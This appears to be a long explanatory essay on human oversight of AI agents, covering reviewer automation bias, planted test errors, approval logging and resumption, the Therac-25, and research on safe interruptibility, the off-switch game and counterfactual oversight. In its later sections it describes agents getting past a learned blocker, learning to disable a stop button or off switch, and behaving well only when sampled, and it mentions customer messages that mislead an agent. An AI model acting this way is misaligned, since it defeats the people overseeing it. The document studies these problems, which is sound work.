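| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed a defect without going through all of these stages. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran the example or asked the agent to check its own work. The share of defects caught rose with Python experience, from 17 per cent among beginners to 57 per cent among advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

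Seeing a failure may make people more attentive only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Remedies

One way to counter automation bias is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and the extra step did not lengthen the task. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

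Judging first therefore makes people more independent, but whether it makes them more accurate depends on how good they are compared with the machine. Judging first suits a radiologist reading a difficult image better than a manager reviewing 300 proposed deletions, who can't reasonably compile their own list. The manager could still write down one expectation, such as "about 40 files, none from Contracts", before opening the agent's list. If the list contains 300 files, either the agent has made a mistake or the manager has misunderstood the job.

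In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested 199 people on other ways of forcing thought. Some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to give their own answer first. With all three designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. The benefit went mainly to those who enjoy thinking hard, and participants liked the most effective designs least. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction could therefore easily pick the one that helps reviewers catch the fewest errors.

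Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption their approval rests on. This might prompt people to run the refund test instead of repeating the example. But any fixed question will become routine by the two-hundredth time, so it makes sense to save such questions for the few actions that nobody can undo.

Independent evidence addresses the problem more directly, because the reviewer no longer relies on the agent's account of its own work. A reviewer approving an invoice could check the warehouse's record of what arrived, and one approving a deletion could open the file beside the copy that the agent says is identical. Showing more of what the automation is doing may not be enough. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that such displays helped operators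 with automation of individual components, but not with automation that took over the steps of a procedure. An agent that carries out a plan resembles the second kind.

Reviewers need practice to keep the skills they use to judge the work. In a 2025 study at four Polish clinics, doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopy patients before they started using AI. Afterwards, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. Other things changed at the clinics over the same months, including the number of patients, so the AI may not explain the whole fall.

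What people practise also matters. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but that they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next without the computer. The clerk who reviews invoices would probably benefit more from deciding twenty cases a month without the agent's recommendation than from typing in payments by hand.

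### Better review or less of it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies should take the needs of reviewers as seriously as the abilities of agents. Supervising a running agent is mostly approving things that are fine, which over time wears down the attention and skill the job requires. Developers may then train the next agent on those approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is short and confident, the agent learns to write short and confident plans.

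They therefore want breaks, rotation between tasks, reviewers who gain nothing from saying yes, and no targets for the number of cases handled. They dispute the objection that people will adapt as they did to search engines, because search engine users judge results, while people supervising an agent have to authorise actions that are part of a long plan. They also dispute the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, because people seldom read explanations closely and no interface can make up for an exhausting shift. Both replies are reasonable, but nobody has tested these measures together on people who supervise agents, and some would be expensive.

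Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues for automating routine approvals instead. People who face constant prompts stop reading them, and some then turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Without an automated check, many users would therefore probably have no check at all.

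That argument is strong for routine commands, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgement. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Whether those people will review well is a harder question. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a conundrum in which operators become less aware, and less able to take over, as a system becomes more reliable.

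How attentive reviewers stay depends partly on which cases they see. Suppose an agent issues 100,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous, and an automated check flags 89 of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| What the reviewer sees | Commands | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only what the check allowed | 98,912 | 11 | 1 in 9,000 |
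| Only what the check flagged | 1,088 | 89 | 1 in 12 |

A person who reviewed the commands that the check allowed would have a huge number to read, with very few dangerous ones among them. The evidence from luggage screening and mammograms suggests that they would find very little. A person who reviews only flagged commands has a manageable number to read, and about one in twelve is dangerous, which is often enough to keep them looking. Nobody then sees the 11 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so the company has to limit the damage those commands can do, for example by keeping backups.

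### Planting errors to test a decision point

A company cannot learn from these experiments how well its own reviewers do. Airports have long measured their screeners directly, using software called threat image projection that inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener sees the threat and presses a button, the software reveals that it was not real. Because this happens during ordinary shifts, it measures how screeners perform when they are as tired and distracted as usual.

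A company can do the same with approvals. It collects mistakes that its agents have made, or nearly made, and puts copies among the real requests. The software must prevent approved copies from running. Planted errors that look odd test only whether people notice oddness, so a false invoice should come from a plausible supplier for a plausible amount. Some planted requests should look suspicious but be legitimate. Without them, a reviewer who refuses everything unusual gets a perfect score, and the company can measure *d* but not *f*, the share of good actions blocked. A refusal should count only if it came in time to stop the action.

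A few planted errors are not enough to measure one reviewer's detection rate accurately. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true rate is about 49 to 94 per cent. Catching 80 out of 100 narrows it to between 71 and 87 per cent. At one planted error per reviewer per week, testing a single reviewer that precisely takes about two years, but a team of ten can produce a usable average in ten weeks. The results should be split by type of error and time of day, since a team could catch 80 per cent of errors overall while everyone misses one type.

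Planting too many errors inflates reviewers' scores. If one real request in a thousand is bad and the company plants one in twenty, reviewers will look harder than they otherwise would. The extra alertness also helps them catch real errors, which may be a good reason to keep planting at the higher rate. But the company can't then stop planting and assume that the detection rate will stay the same.

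The test also covers only the part of the job it imitates. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Spotting a gun on a screen is only one step in stopping a passenger who carries one, and investigators can exploit weaknesses in the other steps. A company should occasionally send a bad request through the entire process, including the message that alerts the reviewer.

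If two people separately review the same real cases, their results can be used to estimate roughly how many errors occurred naturally, as opposed to being planted as a test. Suppose one finds 20 bad invoices, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20, so the second reviewer's 15 are probably about half of all the bad invoices, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, so they missed about five. The true number is usually higher, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

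### Measures that mislead

Most companies rely on figures their software already collects, which can look good even when reviewers miss nearly everything they should catch. Approval rates, the most tempting of these figures, are hard to interpret. The 97 per cent that Anthropic reports for permission prompts may mean only that few of the prompts were bad. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Software that turns ten quick clicks into a permanent "allow" rule may therefore be making permanent a choice the reviewer made while tired.

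Written comments are no better as an early warning. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed 10,104 comments from the same 400 code reviewers whose approval rates had risen. The comments did not become shorter, more repetitive or less specific. Where wording did change, it tended to change after the approval rate had, so a manager waiting for careless comments would notice too late.

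| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's confidence | In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who missed a defect rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases |
| Time until an answer | Among the 400 code reviewers, the median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments fell, probably because requests waited longer in a queue |
| Typing and mouse movement | People who fixed a hidden defect spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading |
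| Eye movements | Differences between people who found defects and people who missed them did not hold up when researchers compared the same person on different tasks |
| Number of errors caught | It rises when the agent gets worse, even if the reviewer catches a smaller share |

Time spent actively working on a case is more informative. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference is the time spent making the fix, and a reviewer who knows about the measure can inflate it by leaving the window open while not working.

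Planted errors are harder to fake, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people start working towards any measure that affects their pay. If a clerk's bonus depends on the score, the clerk has an incentive to learn what the planted invoices look like and stop reading the others. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed error as a signal for a break, a change of task or more training.

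## Recording human decisions and resuming the process

When a bad payment gets past a clerk, the company needs to find out why. If the log contains only "approved, 14:00", the company can't tell whether the clerk overlooked a wrong amount, the screen left the amount out, or the software paid something other than what the clerk approved. Each fault needs a different remedy. The entry can also give the false impression that somebody checked the payment. The developer Dan Holloran argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (2026) that a vague prompt shown forty times a day is worse than no prompt, because each careless click leaves a record of human approval.

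### What to keep

Suppose a shop's agent handles refunds. A customer reports that both items in an order, a £54 lamp and a £40 shade, arrived broken. The agent proposes refunding the full £94, which needs a clerk's approval.

| What to keep | Entry for this refund |
|---|---|
| Exact action proposed | Request 812: refund £94.00 on order 123 to the original card |
| What the clerk saw | Order total £94.00, no earlier refunds, two photographs, the agent's summary |
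| Options offered | Approve, change the amount, refuse, ask a supervisor |
| Answer and any change | Approved, amount unchanged |
| Who answered | The clerk's own account, with authority to refund up to £200 |
| When | Sent 10:00, opened 13:58, answered 14:00 |
| State of the system | Order version 7, refund policy version 3, agent version 5.1 |

Reviewers should see the command the software will run, with its real values. Holloran's example is a screen that shows "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", a mistake most reviewers would spot at once. They would miss it if the screen showed only the agent's statement that it is processing the customer's refund. The company's ordinary code, rather than the agent, should generate the displayed command, because a customer's message may contain instructions that mislead the agent and make its explanation misleading too.

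The record needs to include a copy of what the clerk saw, because the same screen opened a month later would show the order as it is then, perhaps with refunds issued after the decision. It also needs to list the options the clerk was given, because a clerk who could only approve or refuse may have preferred a smaller refund.

The record of who made a decision should distinguish people from programs. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, ran a prototype 150 times with a script that approved every request, so that the runs could finish unattended. Their audit trail recorded that a script had answered. Without that detail, the log would have looked as if a person had approved every request. Their design also logs actions that needed no approval, which helps when a harmful action was one that nobody reviewed.

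### From the pause to the result

Most toolkits for building agents can now pause for a person. The pause is the easy part, and most of the failures come afterwards.

1. **Save the state.** The process may restart several times before anyone answers, so its place has to be on disk. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the documentation for the LangGraph toolkit, the program saves its state under a thread ID and waits indefinitely. Resuming under a different ID starts an empty run. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* describes approvals that can wait for months. Over such periods the agent itself may change, so OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* recommends saving a version marker and resuming with matching code.

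2. **Send the request.** It should carry its own ID, the exact action and the evidence.

3. **Receive the answer.** The software matches it to the request and checks that it makes sense. LangGraph can reject an answer of the wrong type, such as a word where it needs an amount, but if the developer describes the expected answer with a plain JSON Schema, LangGraph displays the description and doesn't enforce it.

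4. **Check that nothing relevant has changed.** This covers the order and the clerk's authority. Holloran recommends checking permission again when the action runs, because the clerk may have changed jobs while the request was waiting. Otherwise, someone who can't issue a $5,000 refund by hand could issue one by clicking "Approve".

5. **Act once.** The software gives the action a unique key, and whatever carries it out refuses to repeat a key it has already used.

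6. **Log the result.** The entry should come from the payment service or the database, since an agent can report a refund that never went through. A refusal needs a reason, such as "amount exceeds order total", or the agent may propose the same thing again.

A program can easily attach an answer to the wrong request. When one step of a LangGraph program asks several questions, LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. Suppose the step asks "Refund the lamp?" and then "Send a replacement?", and the clerk says yes to both. If the program resumes with a new question between them, "Refund the delivery charge?", it applies the second yes to that question. LangChain tells developers to keep the order fixed, and to use IDs when answering several parallel requests together. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* describes a stricter rule, in which an answer must match the request's name and reference.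 If the answer restarts the original action, the action's input must be unchanged, so a forged reply can't turn a £94 refund into a £940 one.

The record should also show whether an approval covers later calls. In OpenAI's toolkit, "always approve" applies to later calls to the same tool for the rest of the run, and OpenAI notes that this setting persists when the run is saved and reloaded. If a reviewer chooses it for one refund, a second refund might go through without a prompt.

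Resuming can repeat work too. When LangGraph resumes, it runs the whole step again from the beginning and supplies the saved answer when it reaches the question. If the step created an "approval pending" entry before asking, each resume creates another one. The repetition is more dangerous when the step asks a language model to write something. If the model drafts an email before the step requests approval, it drafts the email again on resuming, perhaps with different wording, and the program can send text the reviewer never saw. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer on LangChain's forum complains of having to split steps in two so that the work a person checks runs only once. Splitting the step is a nuisance, but it is the right fix because the approved draft should be part of the saved state.

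### A refund approved after the order changed

While request 812 waits, the customer telephones, and a colleague refunds the £40 shade.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent requests a £94 refund, and the system saves order version 7 |
| 11:30 | A colleague refunds £40, which creates version 8 |
| 14:00 | The clerk, whose screen still shows version 7, approves £94 |
| 14:00 | The system finds version 8, pays nothing and marks the approval as stale |
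| 14:01 | It sends request 813: "£40 refunded at 11:30. Refund the remaining £54?" |
| 14:05 | The clerk approves |
| 14:05 | The payment service pays £54 under key 813, but the shop's server crashes before saving the result |
| 14:07 | The server restarts and sends key 813 again, and the payment service returns the earlier result without paying |

The version check prevented the customer from receiving £134 for a £94 order, and the key prevented the crash from causing a second £54 payment. The system could have subtracted £40 and paid the rest without asking, but nobody had approved £54, and the customer might have accepted the £40 as a full settlement.

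A half-second gap remains between checking the order and paying. If the colleague issues another refund in that time, the payment will be wrong even though the check passed. The order database can close the gap by checking the version and reserving the £54 in one indivisible operation, so that any other refund has to wait or fail.

The designer should list the facts the approval depended on and ask the clerk again only if one of them has changed. Here, those facts are the amount already refunded, the card, the policy and the clerk's authority. A new telephone number also creates a new version of the order, but asking the clerk to approve the refund again would add a pointless prompt to the queue.

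### The Therac-25

A system can also lose human input within seconds of its entry. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that treated patients with X-rays or electrons. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a treatment at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key to move past the other entries. The screen showed the corrected treatment, with the messages "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

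The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, and the machine classed the problem as a minor pause. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause. Neither the video nor the audio link to the treatment room was working, so she couldn't tell that the patient was hurt and trying to get up. His prescription was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the first accident, the same quick correction led to a fatal overdose of a second patient.

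The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software checked for edits only during the first part of that time. Leveson and Turner explain that if an operator finished a correction within those eight seconds, the screen and the stored treatment mode changed, but the routine controlling the beam had already read the old mode. Another routine used the new mode to position the equipment in the beam's path. The machine was therefore set partly for X-rays and partly for electrons, and no check compared the two settings.

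The operator had chosen electrons, and her screen showed that choice. A log copied from the screen would have recorded a correct treatment. Only the machine's actual settings would have revealed the mismatch, so a record needs both the decision and what the machine did in response. The result must also come from a reliable measurement. The dose display showed an underdose because radiation had overwhelmed its sensors.

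An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but separate electrical circuits kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. When students at the University of Chicago triggered the error, it only blew fuses. The same error was lethal on the newer machine, which supports Leveson and Turner's warning against blaming a single bug.

### Replaying a run

After the first Tyler accident, engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce Malfunction 54. After the second, the hospital's physicist worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done, and they found that the fault depended on how fast she typed. The physicist had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. AECL's engineer still couldn't reproduce it until the physicist told him to type faster.

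Replaying that run with the same program and the same final entries would have produced a safe treatment. To reproduce the overdose, the replay also needed the mistaken "x", the correction and the interval between them. Another overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, depended on an operator issuing a "set" command just as a counter returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass through a routine. Afterwards nobody could establish whether he had pressed a button or typed the command, and he wasn't sure whether a message had vanished from the screen. Two months later, users asked AECL for a printed audit trail, and its representative replied that the machine didn't have enough memory.

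Most office software doesn't depend on fractions of a second, but the sequence of events still matters. If the colleague refunds £40 just before the clerk approves the full £94, the approval is out of date. If the £40 refund comes just after, it is the mistake, because the full refund has already gone through. Two servers' clocks can easily differ by a second or more, so the order database should number the events as well as record their times.

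Replaying an agent's run also requires the recorded outputs of the language model and the tools, because the model may answer differently the second time and the customer's order may have changed. The replay has to use a dummy payment service, or it will refund the customer again. If developers change the agent to test a fix, the recorded answers may no longer fit the agent's requests. The clerk's approval of £94 doesn't show how the clerk would have answered a request for £54.

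### Evidence of what a long-running agent did

A complete log of a long run may be too long for a reviewer to read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can pick out the decisions a person should check. One test used records of 100 real programming sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. Eight models then had to identify the questionable decision and point to the evidence for it.

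The researchers also built a tool that organises the record before the model reads it. The tool groups each request with the agent's actions and responses, and links every item to its source. Because it uses fixed rules rather than a language model, it can't add events that didn't happen, although the model reading its output can still misinterpret an event.

On average, the eight models found at least one of the correct pieces of evidence in 51 per cent of sessions with the original record and 56 per cent with the organised version, and every model improved. For three of the models, the rate with the original record fell from 67 per cent in the shortest third of sessions to 42 per cent in the longest third, where organising the record added about 11 percentage points.

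In another experiment, the researchers altered a program's behaviour in ways its existing tests didn't catch. The tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol locate the altered code, raising its score from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1, but the model's score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60.

Sun and colleagues also added the tool to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, for five research tasks. In one, a check that an online service was working had passed, but the record showed that the check had used a saved response and never contacted the service. Codex disclosed this only when it had the tool. Five chosen cases can't show how often the tool would help, and none of the experiments measured whether people made better decisions. The experiments do support linking each claim on an approval screen to the original record, but not relying on a model to choose what the reviewer sees, since even with the tool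 the models missed the evidence in more than 40% of sessions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring or lending and some used in medical devices. It probably wouldn't require it for a shop's refund agent. Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release and during use.

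The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12* lists the minimum that these systems' logs must contain: the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people involved in verifying the result. Article 12 doesn't mention what those people saw or which options they had. A company could arguably comply with it by keeping a log that doesn't help explain a bad approval, although the Act's separate duties on human oversight may require more.

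Under Article 19, providers (the companies that supply a system) must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change both periods.

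None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* now gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Six months may be too short to find out what went wrong. A customer might dispute a refund after eight months, and a pattern of bad approvals might take a year to notice.

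### The costs of keeping records

Limited storage is now seldom a good reason not to record decisions in full. A thousand decisions a day at 200 kilobytes each come to about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory card. Saving 20 megabytes of system state with every decision would take about 7 terabytes a year, but a company can avoid this by storing each version of the policy or the agent once and recording only its number with each decision.

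Privacy is a more serious problem, because the refund record contains a customer's purchases and photographs and shows how long the clerk took. OpenAI warns that its saved state includes whatever information the application gave the agent, so developers should keep passwords and other secrets out of it. A company can restrict who reads the full records and delete personal details once the period for disputes has passed. Deleting them means it can no longer replay those cases exactly, which is usually acceptable for a £94 refund but may not be for a radiation dose. Training a model on the clerk's decisions would be a new use of the records and needs its own justification.

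Records can also make reviewers defensive. A clerk who expects trouble over a bad approval, but never over a mistaken refusal, has a reason to refuse anything unusual. In the earlier invoice example, if detailed logging makes a clerk more careful and raises the share of wrong payments caught from 90 to 95 per cent, it saves £5 per invoice. But if the same caution raises the share of good payments blocked from 3 to 10 per cent, it costs about £7 per invoice, so the logging makes the review worse overall.

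A company can reduce this effect by examining refusals as closely as approvals and, when something goes wrong, by checking the screen and the software before reviewing what the clerk did. It should ask for a written reason only when the clerk changes the amount or overrides a warning, since the other fields in the record can't show why the clerk did so.

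## Learning from human decisions and predicting them

A shop that keeps records of its clerk's refund decisions can use them to train software to predict future ones. The software learns which kinds of request the clerk approves or refuses, and can then handle new requests in seconds at any hour. But it also learns from the requests the clerk approved without reading on busy afternoons. The designer therefore has to choose between predicting what the clerk usually does and predicting what the clerk would do with enough time to think.

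Old decisions can influence software that wasn't trained on them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) examines language models that see similar past cases while applying a written policy. The recorded outcomes of those cases swayed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under every public policy in the experiment. Most of the requests were close calls that the policy didn't directly settle, and a careless old approval can do the most damage in such cases.

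### A person blocks, then a model takes over

An early attempt to hand over a reviewer's job in this way used video games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted to prevent a reinforcement learning agent from making even one harmful mistake. Such an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, so it normally has to do something harmful before it can learn not to.

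A person watched an agent play a slowed-down game and saw each move before it took effect. If a move would cause a "catastrophe", the person blocked it, a safe move replaced it, and the agent received a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained an image-recognition program, the Blocker, to copy the person's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the agent for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers set it to block doubtful moves too, because a missed catastrophe was worse than a needless block.

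| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that were penalized but not blocked caused fewer, but never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, the agent seemed to forget how bad the catastrophe was and had to cause another to relearn it. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had never supervised, including one the researchers had rewarded for causing catastrophes.

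Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, which lets it replay part of the easy first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed because that position looked unlike its training images, and deaths rose almost to the level without supervision. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the person's recorded decisions and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20. That is a good reason to check old decisions before training on them. The failure also shows that an agent rewarded for getting past a copy of a reviewer may find the cases the copy gets wrong, without any intention to deceive.

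Saunders and colleagues calculated how much human time the method needs:

human time = time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per decision, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 decisions, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. Collecting them therefore took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one in about 100,000 decisions, and collecting 120 examples would take about 111 days. The estimate for a more complicated game, Montezuma's Revenge, was at least a year. The experiments also included only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, which excludes mistakes like a bad contract that causes trouble months later.

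Later researchers tried to reduce the human time required. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) combined interventions with demonstrations, so that the agent could start from a person's example instead of from random moves. Work on learning from interventions has continued, for example in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025). Language models haven't removed the Road Runner problem, but they have made the 2017 estimates less relevant to office work, because a model trained on text about lost contracts doesn't need 120 examples to recognise a dangerous deletion.

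### When interruptions distort learning

Saunders and colleagues penalised blocked moves so that the agent would learn from them, but an agent can also learn unintended lessons from being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, compared with 0.6 for sorting. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If each trip would otherwise bring in one box, the average reward per trip falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even in dry weather. An agent might learn to disable its stop button for the same reason.

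Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. It should end up behaving as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. They propose interrupting the agent with a button that temporarily changes its own behaviour, for example by making a robot drive itself indoors. If a person carries the robot indoors instead, the interruption becomes part of the world it learns about.

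Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of a move from its reward plus the value of the best move available next. A forced retreat doesn't change which next move is best, so it doesn't distort the estimate. Sarsa, a similar method, instead uses the value of the move the agent actually makes next, even a forced one, so it learns that going outside leads to retreats. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, that Sarsa is not, and that a small change to Sarsa fixes this. They also prove that a weaker form of safe interruptibility is possible even for an idealised agent that no real computer could run.

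The theorem requires the agent to keep trying every move in every situation, so the button can't always work while the agent is learning. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button works with probability 1 − *c*/√*n* on the agent's *n*th visit to a situation, where *c* is a number between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1, the button fails one time in ten on the hundredth visit and one time in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but slows the learning. One failure may be too many if the agent is at the edge of a cliff, so the theorem is more useful as a warning about what agents learn from interruptions than as a design for an emergency stop.

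*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the idea into a simple test. An agent crosses a grid where one square stops it half the time, and it can take a detour to press a button that disables the stop. A safely interruptible agent ignores the button. The test can fail if the agent knows in advance whether the square will stop it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several agents learning at once. Orseau and Armstrong left open what to do about planned interruptions, such as a shutdown at two every morning. An agent should prepare for such a shutdown without resisting it, perhaps by finishing the file it is copying.

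### When a machine gains by waiting

An agent that doesn't resist interruption may still have no reason to ask for a decision. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine does better by letting a person decide. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine aims to benefit the person but is uncertain whether the action would do so.

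Suppose an agent is considering deleting an old folder. There is a 60 per cent chance that this is worth £10 to the manager and a 40 per cent chance that it costs the manager £10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or £2 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the manager always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or £6, because the manager stops every bad deletion. The machine therefore gains £4 by waiting. In general, the gain is

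Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where *U* is the value of the action, π(*U*) is the chance that the person allows an action with that value, and E means the average over what the machine thinks possible. If the person never makes mistakes, Δ can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Human error reduces the gain. If the manager is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth £4 and the gain is £2. At 60 per cent, the gain disappears. When the possible benefit and harm are equal, as here, waiting helps only if the person is right more often than the machine's best guess. If the machine is 99 per cent sure, waiting for a manager who is right 95 per cent of the time gains nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.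 Waiting also gains nothing if the manager approves everything, because the result is the same as acting at once.

Making the machine less certain strengthens its reason to wait, but a machine that is too uncertain is of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes both points. The game also leaves out the time and effort of asking and covers only one decision. If the machine could learn what the person wants another way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. The largest assumption is that the machine is trying to benefit the person. The result is a good reason to build systems that treat a refusal as information, but it doesn't show that any existing agent does so.

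### The counterfactual loop

No one can wait for a person a million times a day. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposes the counterfactual loop for such cases. Each decision works as follows:

1. The system flips a biased coin that has a tiny chance of coming up heads, such as 0.001 per cent.
2. If it comes up heads, the system sends the case and its context to a person, who can take hours to answer.
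3. Heads or tails, the system predicts what the person would eventually say if consulted.
4. The system acts on that prediction without waiting.
5. Any real answer becomes an example for improving later predictions.

The real consultations give the system something definite to predict and show how often it is right. They don't let the person approve or veto the action, because even when the coin lands heads, the person may answer long after the system has acted. Being picked by the coin therefore doesn't make a payment any safer.

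If a system consults a person on 0.001 per cent of its decisions, a million decisions a day lead to about ten consultations. If each takes 45 minutes, one person can do them all in a working day. Approving all million decisions at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, or nearly 350 people working eight hours each.

Christiano's first argument for the loop is its low cost. He also argues that it can lead to better decisions, because the person has time to investigate and consult others. A clerk with ten seconds might approve the invoice for the broken machine, but would phone the warehouse if given 45 minutes. If the system predicts what the clerk would decide after that call, it can hold similar invoices immediately. In principle, a committee or even a whole electorate could take the clerk's place. The loop also means that nobody has to write down every goal in advance, since the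 system can predict people's objections to situations that no rule covers.

### Objections to predicting the answer

Christiano accepts the most obvious objection, that the prediction may be wrong, and says that a weak predictor may need to consult people often. He argues that a strong one would fail only by mispredicting the person or by repeating a mistake the person would have made anyway. He also suggests recording some real decisions, having people think about them at length, and testing whether the software or a person under normal time pressure comes closer to the considered answer. If the software does, the case for keeping the hurried person is much weaker. This seems the right comparison, and a company could run it on a few hundred old invoices.

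Human decisions are harder to predict in unfamiliar cases. The Road Runner Blocker failed partly because its training had ended before the agent found its new strategy. Christiano's loop keeps consulting people on a random sample of cases, so new kinds of case eventually appear among the examples. The system must not be able to tell which cases will be sampled, or it could behave well only on those.

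With a coin this biased, though, "eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose one decision in 100,000 is a serious mistake that the predictor misses. Ten of these happen every day, but the coin flips would select one only about once in 27 years. Even if the predictor were right in all 3,650 consultations in a year, the system could still be making about 800 wrong decisions a day. A designer can raise the chance of heads for large or unusual payments, but random consultation is a poor way to find rare disasters, so guarding against them requires limits on what the system can do, regardless of its predictions.

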